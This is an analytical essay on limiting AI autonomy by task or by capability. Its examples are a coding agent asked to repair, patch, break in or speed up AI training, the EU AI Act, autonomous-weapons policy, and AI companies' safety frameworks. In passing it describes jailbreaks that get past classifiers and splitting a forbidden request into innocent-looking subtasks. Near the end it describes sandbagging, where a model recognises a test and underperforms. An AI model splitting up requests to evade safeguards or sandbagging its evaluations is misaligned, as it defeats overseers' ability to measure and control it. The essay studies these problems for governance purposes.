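# Limiting AI autonomy by task when one general capability serves every task

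## One model, permitted tasks and forbidden tasks

Task-based limits on AI autonomy are rules that let an AI system act on its own in some kinds of work and restrict or forbid it in others. A hospital might let a system draft letters unsupervised but require a doctor to check any diagnosis. An AI company might let anyone use its model to repair software but not to attack it. Such rules are easy to state for a machine built for one job, but general-purpose models complicate them because the same model uses the same skills for permitted and forbidden work. The main alternative is to base the rules on what a model can do, regardless of how people use it.

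Suppose one coding agent, a language model connected to a code editor and a command line, receives four requests. The owner of an online shop wants it to fix a failing test on the shop's website (the repair). The maintainer of a software library wants it to find and patch a memory bug, an error that lets a program read or overwrite memory it should not (the patch). A stranger wants it to find the same bug in order to break into machines that run the library (the break-in). An engineer at an AI company wants it to speed up the code that will train the company's next model (the speed-up).

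In all four tasks, the agent reads code it did not write, guesses why the program behaves as it does, changes something, runs the result and tries again. The patch and the break-in also both require the agent to locate the memory error and work out which input triggers it. The agent then produces either a corrected library for the maintainer or an exploit for the stranger, meaning code that lets an attacker use the error. But a maintainer can also have a use for an exploit, since a working one is very good proof that a suspected bug is real.

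Recent models provide evidence of the overlap. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. Two earlier models, run on roughly 7,000 entry points into software repositories, had each managed a single crash at the third of five levels of severity. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, taking full control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this and attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which it said also made the model better at patching. Its successor, Mythos 5, succeeded in 88.4% of trials on a test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to figures that Data Science Dojo drew from Anthropic's documentation. In another task Mythos 5 made the training of a smaller AI model about 70 times faster, so a single model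 was strong at both the break-in and something close to the speed-up.

The abilities needed for permitted and forbidden tasks do not overlap completely, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, treats finding a vulnerability and exploiting it as distinct abilities that had advanced unevenly. On an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Its advantage at finding bugs was much less clear. In curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Spending may also explain part of the jump in bugs that companies found with the model, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search.

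The rules for the four requests differ far more than the skills they require. Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the general public in June 2026, are one example. Anthropic trained classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and responses, to sort cybersecurity work into four categories from prohibited to benign. The repair counts as benign because it is ordinary debugging. Most of the patch is allowed too, although the classifiers aim to block the search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. The classifiers block the break-in because it involves exploit development. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* separately bars anyone from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities unless the system's owner has authorised the work.

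As for the speed-up, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a classifier aimed at frontier AI development, such as building distributed training infrastructure. In the company's apps, a request that triggers it goes to a weaker model. The stated worry is that outsiders could build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, a different kind of reason from the one against burglary. At launch, the restriction made answers less effective without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made it visible after critics objected.

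### Capability, function, autonomy and permission

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model trained broadly enough to do many kinds of task without being built for any one of them. To count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission quotes it, a model must display "significant generality" and be competent at a wide range of distinct tasks. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares such a model to a Swiss army knife and contrasts it with a program that only classifies tumours. A regulator can describe in detail what a good tumour classifier looks like and who should use it, but nobody can list in advance every use of the knife, and listing every use of the model would be even harder.

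An *agent* is a model connected to tools so that it can take several steps towards a goal. European law has no separate definition of the term, but the European Commission finds broad agreement that an agent receives information from its environment and takes actions that may affect it. The coding agent therefore includes its tools as well as its model. Without the command line, the model can still write an exploit as text, but it can no longer run it, see it fail and correct it.

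*Capability* is what a system can do, whether or not anyone allows or asks it to. *Permission* is what the people in charge of a deployment authorise it to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework written at ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that human organisations routinely separate the two. An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an unusually clear example because they have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went to everyone with the safeguards on. A successful jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, also shows the difference, because the user obtains the forbidden help although nobody has changed the weights or granted permission.

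*Function* is the job a system is used for, described by its purpose or effect. Patching a software library and breaking into someone's computer draw on much the same capability, but patching makes the library safer, while the break-in gives an intruder access. The distinction between capability and function matters because a description of function usually includes facts outside the model, such as who owns the computer.

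*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. It can vary while the model and the job stay the same. The shop's agent might propose a correction and wait for the owner to accept it, or it might put the correction live overnight without approval. A more capable system doesn't need to have more autonomy. Zheng and colleagues note that an organisation may tightly restrict a highly capable system and give a weaker one more freedom within a narrow task.

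A rule can forbid a function outright or allow it only under human supervision. Anthropic's usage policy does both. It prohibits using its models to develop weapons, and for uses such as medical diagnosis, it requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it.

### Two places to put the limit

A *function-based limit* restricts a system according to the job it is doing. This is attractive because it leaves useful work alone. The shop owner and the library's maintainer can still use a strong model, while the stranger is refused. If the forbidden job is rare, hardly anyone else should notice the limit. Anthropic estimated that its original restriction on frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

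A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers a rule for the whole model, whatever it is used for. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields including AI. In June 2026, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not reached it. Capability thresholds are attractive because the people applying the rule do not need to know anyone's purpose. They test the model before the four requests arrive, so the result does not depend on who is telling the truth about owning the library.

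In practice, crossing a capability threshold often triggers limits by function, among other measures. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore protects the model's weights against theft, a measure that applies to every use of the model. It also runs classifiers that block particular kinds of chemical and biological requests and let the rest through.

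### What makes a limit stable

A *stable limit* keeps separating what it was meant to separate as models improve, without blocking too much useful work. The condition about useful work is needed because an agent that refused all programming would never assist a break-in, but it would be no use to the shop. The people who set a limit can revise it and keep it stable if it still separates the same things. A limit can lose stability in three ways.

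One problem is that the difference between a permitted task and a forbidden one cannot be observed. In penetration testing, a security professional attacks a system with its owner's consent. Anthropic says that context separates this legitimate work from harmful attacks, specifically who is doing the work and under what authorisation. But the agent mostly sees code and a message. A library's maintainer and a stranger can send the same code, and both can claim to maintain the library. Whoever enforces the rule must therefore rely on a measurable proxy, such as the wording of the request or a check on the user's identity.

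Proxies misclassify some requests, and adjusting them to miss fewer harmful requests makes them block more harmless ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so its classifiers pass only requests that look very clearly safe, and it accepted that they would stop some harmless work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to send the user to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer, so this error was easy to correct. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 met its threshold for help with known weapons, and applied the protections anyway.

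A limit also fails when the same act can be described as another function, even if nobody hides anything. The engineer who wants the speed-up can ask for a faster routine for multiplying matrices, then for less traffic between processors, then for a lower cloud-computing bill. Each request describes real work that other programs need too, and together they may add up to most of what the engineer wanted. An exploit written to confirm a bug is likewise both a step in the patch and the main component of the break-in. Under the October 2026 terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security professionals wider access, any user may look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known ones. But validating an exploit, which a maintainer does between finding a bug and patching it, may still set off the classifiers for a user without verification. Better information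 about the maintainer would settle whether to trust the request, but not which of the two functions the exploit belongs to.

Finally, progress can make the line between permitted and forbidden tasks obsolete. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have, the jailbreak would have rated as serious on the company's draft severity scale. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic's rule for bug-finding in Fable 5 changes as other models improve, since it blocks what other widely available models cannot do. The company therefore doesn't have to maintain a list of forbidden bugs that would soon be out of date. But a competitor's next release can change what the rule covers, even if Fable 5 and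 the harm a given bug could do stay the same.

Fixed capability tests also become outdated. The UK government's AI Security Institute has built progressively harder cyber evaluations since 2023. Two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to do so in a controlled setting. A threshold set at the old beginner level would now apply the same rule to models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

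Both kinds of limit appear today in several types of document. AI companies put most function-based limits in their usage policies and put capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of model ability or use to safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for instance, covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns largely to the usage policy. The EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Export control lists cover some software for developing weapons but, as Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* explains, the main international list and the EU's own exclude software that is generally available to the public. Military policies on autonomous weapons limit functions such as choosing targets, and some proposals would ban automated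 AI research.

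## Limits that name a function, in product law and in weapons policy

In a rule that limits an AI system by its function, "function" can mean four things: what the maker sells the system for, what the user wants to achieve, the sector the work belongs to, or the effect the work has. These usually match for a machine built for one job. A firm sells a tumour classifier for reading scans, a radiologist in a hospital reads scans with it, and a patient gets a diagnosis. The four meanings do not match for the coding agent and its four requests.

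Suppose a legislator wants to stop AI agents from carrying out break-ins or developing stronger AI on their own, but wants to leave other work unrestricted. A sector rule cannot name acts, so assume it restricts work for AI companies and work on critical infrastructure such as power and water.

| Request | Maker's purpose | User's purpose | Sector | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
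| Patch | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted if the library runs in, say, a power station | Allowed |
| Break-in | Allowed | Forbidden | Restricted only if the target is in a named sector | Forbidden |
| Speed-up | Allowed | Forbidden | Restricted | Forbidden if a stronger model results |

Judging the four requests by the maker's purpose gives the same result each time, because all four use one coding assistant sold by one company. But a regulator can check the maker's purpose before the first sale by reading the manual and the advertising, without guessing at users' motives. Judging by the user's purpose sorts the requests as the legislator wanted, but that purpose is in the user's mind, and the user has every reason to lie about it. Sector is much easier to check but sorts the requests badly, because a limit based on it delays a patch for a water company and lets an intruder go through the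 web shop's accounts.

Legislators care about effects, but these often come too late to use in deciding whether the agent may start. An action can also have both good and bad effects. A published patch protects the machines it is installed on, but attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the bug and attack every machine whose owner hasn't updated.

### The EU AI Act's two tracks

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, starts from a system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in the system's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses the system in its work.

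Under Article 6, an intended purpose can make a system *high-risk* in two ways. The system may be a product that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The annex lists specific purposes within each area. Under employment, it lists filtering job applications, so it does not cover a system that only books interviews. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it (Articles 8 to 15).

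Under Article 6(3), a system that performs a narrow procedural task, or does preparatory work for a person's assessment, can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A tool that sorts job applications by date would probably qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks candidates by their likely performance would not, even if a manager approves the ranking. High-risk status therefore depends partly on how much of a human decision the system takes over. The Act covers effects mainly through the practices forbidden in Article 5, which include manipulative techniques that aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect.

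The version of the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on the use its provider intends. The provider of a general-purpose model intends no particular listed use, so the model would not have counted as high-risk. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on the model would then have been responsible for all the high-risk duties, including those about data and testing that only the model's maker could properly meet.

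Treating every general-purpose model as high-risk because somebody might use it to filter job applications had the opposite fault. Its maker would have had to manage the risks of every use in the annex, even those no customer had in mind. In December 2022 the member states nevertheless proposed extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, with an exemption for providers that excluded those uses in good faith. In June 2023 the European Parliament instead proposed duties for the underlying models.

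The final Act is closer to the Parliament's approach. Its Chapter V places duties on the makers of general-purpose models regardless of how the models are used. Under Article 53 they must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 51 classifies models with "high-impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model has them if it was trained with enough compute, which is a proxy for ability. Article 55 requires the makers of these models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Act therefore applies function-based rules to systems and a capability threshold to models.

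Both tracks apply when a deployer uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. Suppose a furniture company subscribes to a general-purpose assistant for writing letters, and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The company therefore takes on a provider's duties, including a formal assessment that the system complies, as well as a deployer's duties under Article 26. The assistant's seller is no longer the provider of that system. Under Article 25(2), it must still cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the seller also made the model, its duties for the model continue either way.

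This puts the burden on the party that knows the purpose, which seems right, but it relies on that party to notice that the purpose has changed and to admit it. A manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot doesn't alter the product, and may not know that the company has just become a provider under EU law. The seller can limit its own legal exposure by adding a sentence to its terms. The rule still has some use, because an applicant who suspects unfair treatment can complain, and an authority can then ask for the records. But it works mainly after the event, and best against organisations that keep records.

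None of the four requests to the coding agent is in itself a listed high-risk use. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, and an agent that patches a library for a water company is not normally a safety component of the waterworks. The Act's rules for models come closest to covering the break-in, because the recitals (the Act's explanatory preamble) include offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks that makers should consider. Those rules address the model's ability to break in, while the stranger's actual break-in falls under criminal law.

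The tracks also have different timetables. The forbidden practices have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce the latter until a year later. Under the original text, the rules for the uses listed in Annex III were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Companies thus have the most time to prepare for the part of the Act that was written first, around functions.

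### Critical functions in weapons policy

The AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). The international argument over weapons has centred on two functions, selecting a target and attacking it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls these the *critical functions*. The ICRC (2016) defined an autonomous weapon as one that can perform both without human intervention. In this definition, "select" covers searching for or detecting a target, identifying it and tracking it, as well as the final choice.

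Autonomy in other functions doesn't make a weapon autonomous. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target and gives the order to fire. The limit is defined more by effect than by sector or purpose, because it applies to the steps that lead directly to someone's death.

The definition doesn't need rewriting when recognition software improves, because the same two functions describe both older guns and newer drones. The Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun that entered service in 1980, already searches for and detects threats on its own, as Sari (2026) points out in a working paper on target selection. Machine learning now lets weapons recognise targets in more changeable surroundings, and Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of target and more environments. But a drone hunting people in a town is far more dangerous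 than a gun firing at missiles over open sea, and a government can't use the definition to decide which to ban. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) therefore called for a treaty that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate all the others.

United States policy has distinguished autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons since the Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself into a ship its operator has chosen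 is therefore semi-autonomous, no matter how sophisticated its guidance system is.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that some weapons pass a senior review. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that the directive does not require a human "in the loop", that is, a person who approves each attack. Officials often describe it as having that requirement.

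Under the 2012 text, three kinds of weapon could go through the ordinary approval process: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks without selecting humans as targets; and autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as some forms of electronic attack) to equipment. Three senior officials had to approve any other intended use before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive most of these requirements in cases of urgent need, but not the legal review. The autonomy permitted therefore depended on the weapon's military purpose (defence of a base), its effect (lethal or not) and its kind of target (people or equipment).

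Policymakers can revise such a list even when the technology hasn't changed. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, provided they aim at equipment. An analyst quoted by Breaking Defense thought this would make it easier to arm a robot dog. Human Rights Watch (2023) had other objections to the policy and urged the Pentagon to open its reviews to scrutiny and limit its waivers.

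The 2012 text also excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. The directive's review would therefore not have applied if an army had told the coding agent to choose enemy computers and break into them by itself.

### One weapon, several permissions

Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon that can operate autonomously may still count as semi-autonomous if its permitted use is restricted. Anduril's marketing says its Altius drones can carry out an entire mission alone, with an operator who supervises and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described a more restrictive practice. The drone finds a possible target and the operator decides whether to engage, which makes it a semi-autonomous weapon when used this way.

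The separation can work in an army because the users are known and answer to superiors. The 2012 directive made senior commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody employed or modified a weapon outside its approved category. Anthropic has no such authority over a stranger who asks for an exploit. The directive also required some of the restriction to be built into the machine, so that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not select new targets by itself if it lost contact.

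Outsiders find it harder to tell which permission was in force. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, where pro-government forces had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded from the reported lack of a data link that the drone had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputed this and maintains that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. An inspector could learn what the drone was capable of by taking it apart, but would need its settings, orders and radio logs to learn what it had been allowed to do in a particular attack.

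Jamming adds a military reason to relax the limit. During Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their course, identify and prioritise targets and detonate after losing the signal. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian weapon, the V2U, that reportedly does everything from perceiving a target to attacking it without an operator. An army that insists on human approval may lose a drone each time the enemy cuts the link, and these losses grow with the enemy's jamming, regardless of the drone's own abilities.

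A specific target group is also less definite than it sounds. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack such a formation twenty minutes after reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose or have begun to select targets themselves. A better recognition system would make the hunt more likely to succeed, but the commander still wouldn't know which description is right.

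A tighter definition might set a time limit or a geographic boundary, either of which would be easier to check than the operator's intent. But the vagueness is partly deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon's operating environment. Commanders can therefore treat the open sea and a crowded town differently, but outsiders can hardly audit whether they meet the standard.

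### What governments agreed in Geneva

International law has no limit of this kind yet. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, ended a week of talks in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. They gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting ends.

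Much of the dispute was over whether new rules are needed. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most of the participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention requires consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss president of the conference defended the result as a significant step, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

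The failure is weak evidence about whether a limit on critical functions could work. States that don't want to be restricted would presumably resist a capability threshold for weapons at least as strongly, since it would restrict machines they intend to operate under human control. The failure does leave the definition unsettled. The UN guidance that JURIST quotes refers to weapons that "identify, select and engage" targets, while the American text starts at selection. The difference is slight for a drone that does all three, but it matters more when one system identifies a target, a person approves it and another system attacks.

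### A supplier's limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the limit on autonomous weapons became the subject of a contract dispute. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon, including for classified work, on terms that excluded mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The government had rarely if ever applied that label to an American AI firm, since the label exists mainly to keep hostile suppliers out.

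Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two exclusions on different grounds. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but objected that present models were not reliable enough to run them and that proper oversight did not yet exist. This limit names a function, but the argument for it is partly about capability, and that argument will weaken if models become more reliable.

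The objection to surveillance gets stronger as models improve. American agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations. Each purchase may reveal little, but Amodei argued that a capable model could automatically combine the records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, on a huge scale. An analyst could describe every step as ordinary work on commercial data, so the dispute over this exclusion was partly about whether to classify such work as surveillance.

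The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of doing either thing, and that the law and its own policies already dealt with both. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, particularly if a commander might have to seek the company's agreement in an emergency. The objection has merit, because elected governments answer for military decisions in a way that suppliers do not, and it would be hard to plan around a different list of exclusions from each of a dozen suppliers. But "all lawful uses" is also a function-based limit. It forbids the functions that the law forbids, and makes the government the first judge of whether a use is one of them. It doesn't restrict uses that the law fails to address, which Amodei thought included assembling purchased data.

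Anthropic sued in March 2026. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and a supply-chain designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered the case, so that designation remained in force. Neither court had to decide whether the two exclusions were wise.

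A presidential memorandum on AI and national security, issued in June 2026, has since ordered officials to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy. Exceptions last at most a year, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it annually. A supplier that insists on forbidding certain functions may now risk losing the whole contract, even though the directive the Pentagon cites as a safeguard can change every year.

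### Proposing a target and selecting it

Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and passes them to people for approval. It doesn't fire weapons itself. Under the American definition, it isn't an autonomous weapon, and a weapon that attacks targets an operator has approved through Maven can still be semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's broader reading of "select", however, Maven does several of the listed jobs, because it helps to search for, detect and identify targets, leaving the final choice to a human.

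The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested that division of labour. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

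A pace of 1,000 targets in a day, or about one every minute and a half, doesn't by itself show that approval had become a formality. If each target needed ten minutes of one person's attention, the day's list would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could cover in eight-hour shifts. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war started. It would help to know how long reviewers spent on each proposal, what they could look at besides Maven's own display, and how many proposals they turned down.

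Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could well be true even if the officials are right about too much reliance on AI. Software that correctly displays an old record of a building will mislead a reviewer who has no newer source, and people made mistakes from outdated records long before AI. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell how much the strike depended on Maven and how much on the age of the data.

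Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. This complicates the contract dispute, because Anthropic could forbid fully autonomous weapons in its terms, but its chief executive could not say what the model had contributed to the strike. Knowing Claude's role would not necessarily have shown a breach, because the company's terms allowed Claude to assist human targeting decisions.

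Proposing can be kept separate from selecting only if the human reviewer has the time, a second source of information and the real power to refuse needed to reach a different answer. Better software may make this harder. A reviewer who sees 100 proposals in a shift will find about ten errors if one proposal in ten is wrong, and will stay alert. If only one in a thousand is wrong, errors will come about once every ten shifts, and checking each proposal will start to feel pointless. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses the same danger in civilian systems by requiring providers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

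The military definitions contain no such test. They depend on whether a person selected the target, so an approval after three seconds satisfies them as well as one after an hour. Just Security says the revised directive should address AI that advises commanders before anyone aims a weapon, since autonomy may in future lie less in the single weapon than in the network around it. The directive could do this through minimum review times and a count of refused proposals. An auditor could read both from a log without deciding what the operator was thinking.

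## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

An AI company can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold before anyone uses it, whereas limits on critical functions depend on an operator's decisions, which outsiders can seldom see. Companies set out most of their capability thresholds in safety frameworks. For each threshold, they describe a threat, decide what ability a model would need to make that threat serious, test models for that ability, and add safeguards if a model has it or if they can't rule that out.

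Biological weapons are the usual example. The worry is that a model might help someone with a little scientific training make a weapon they couldn't make alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. Assistance is judged against what was possible with the tools available in 2021, so a model that merely repeats a textbook stays below the threshold. Specialists wrote OpenAI's tests, which cover five stages from the first idea to the weapon's release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must secure it against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model.

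OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Reaching that score doesn't trigger anything by itself. OpenAI can check the result with slower studies, such as laboratory trials or experts' attempts to misuse the model. A group of senior staff then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can reject it, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore work for the company that loses money if the release is late.

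### Why a test can miss ability

A test shows what a model did under the tester's conditions, and an attacker may get more out of the model. Suppose the coding agent writes a working exploit in 10% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt per bug will probably report a weak ability, but an attacker can run the agent 20 times and keep whichever exploit works. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed about 88% of the time. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that some tests from its policy's first year lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

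Safety training can also hide ability, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens scores zero even if it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best tools available. The company still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

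Better tools won't help if a model *sandbags*, meaning that it recognises a test and does worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes this or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of its analysis, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

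A safety margin would help with all of these problems, but companies struggle to measure one. Anthropic's original policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model could be scaled up by that much before it became dangerous. In 2024 the company conceded that it couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The policy was built on *AI Safety Levels*, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to know more by the time it needed them.

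Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, separated the levels of ability from the safeguards. Previously, "level 3" had meant both a kind of model and the protection around it. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the other main revisions. The 2023 policy had treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic decided this trigger was too low and made it a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them. Instead, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

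Anthropic first applied the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly against help with chemical and biological weapons. In the same month it narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people with unguarded access, which they were more likely to get through a jailbreak than through a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but a company that changes a standard in the month it first has to meet it will struggle to convince outsiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

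Version 3.0 replaced much of this in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) had expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that this could persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found the preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that a novice could make a weapon. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but its doubts left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

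The other difficulty was putting the safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought that this would defeat their purpose. It instead separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

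Critics see this as a weakening, because a promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards became partly a set of public goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, anticipates that some people will be upset about the loss of "hard commitments". It replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair point about the text, but it means that the original promise was weaker than many readers had thought. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

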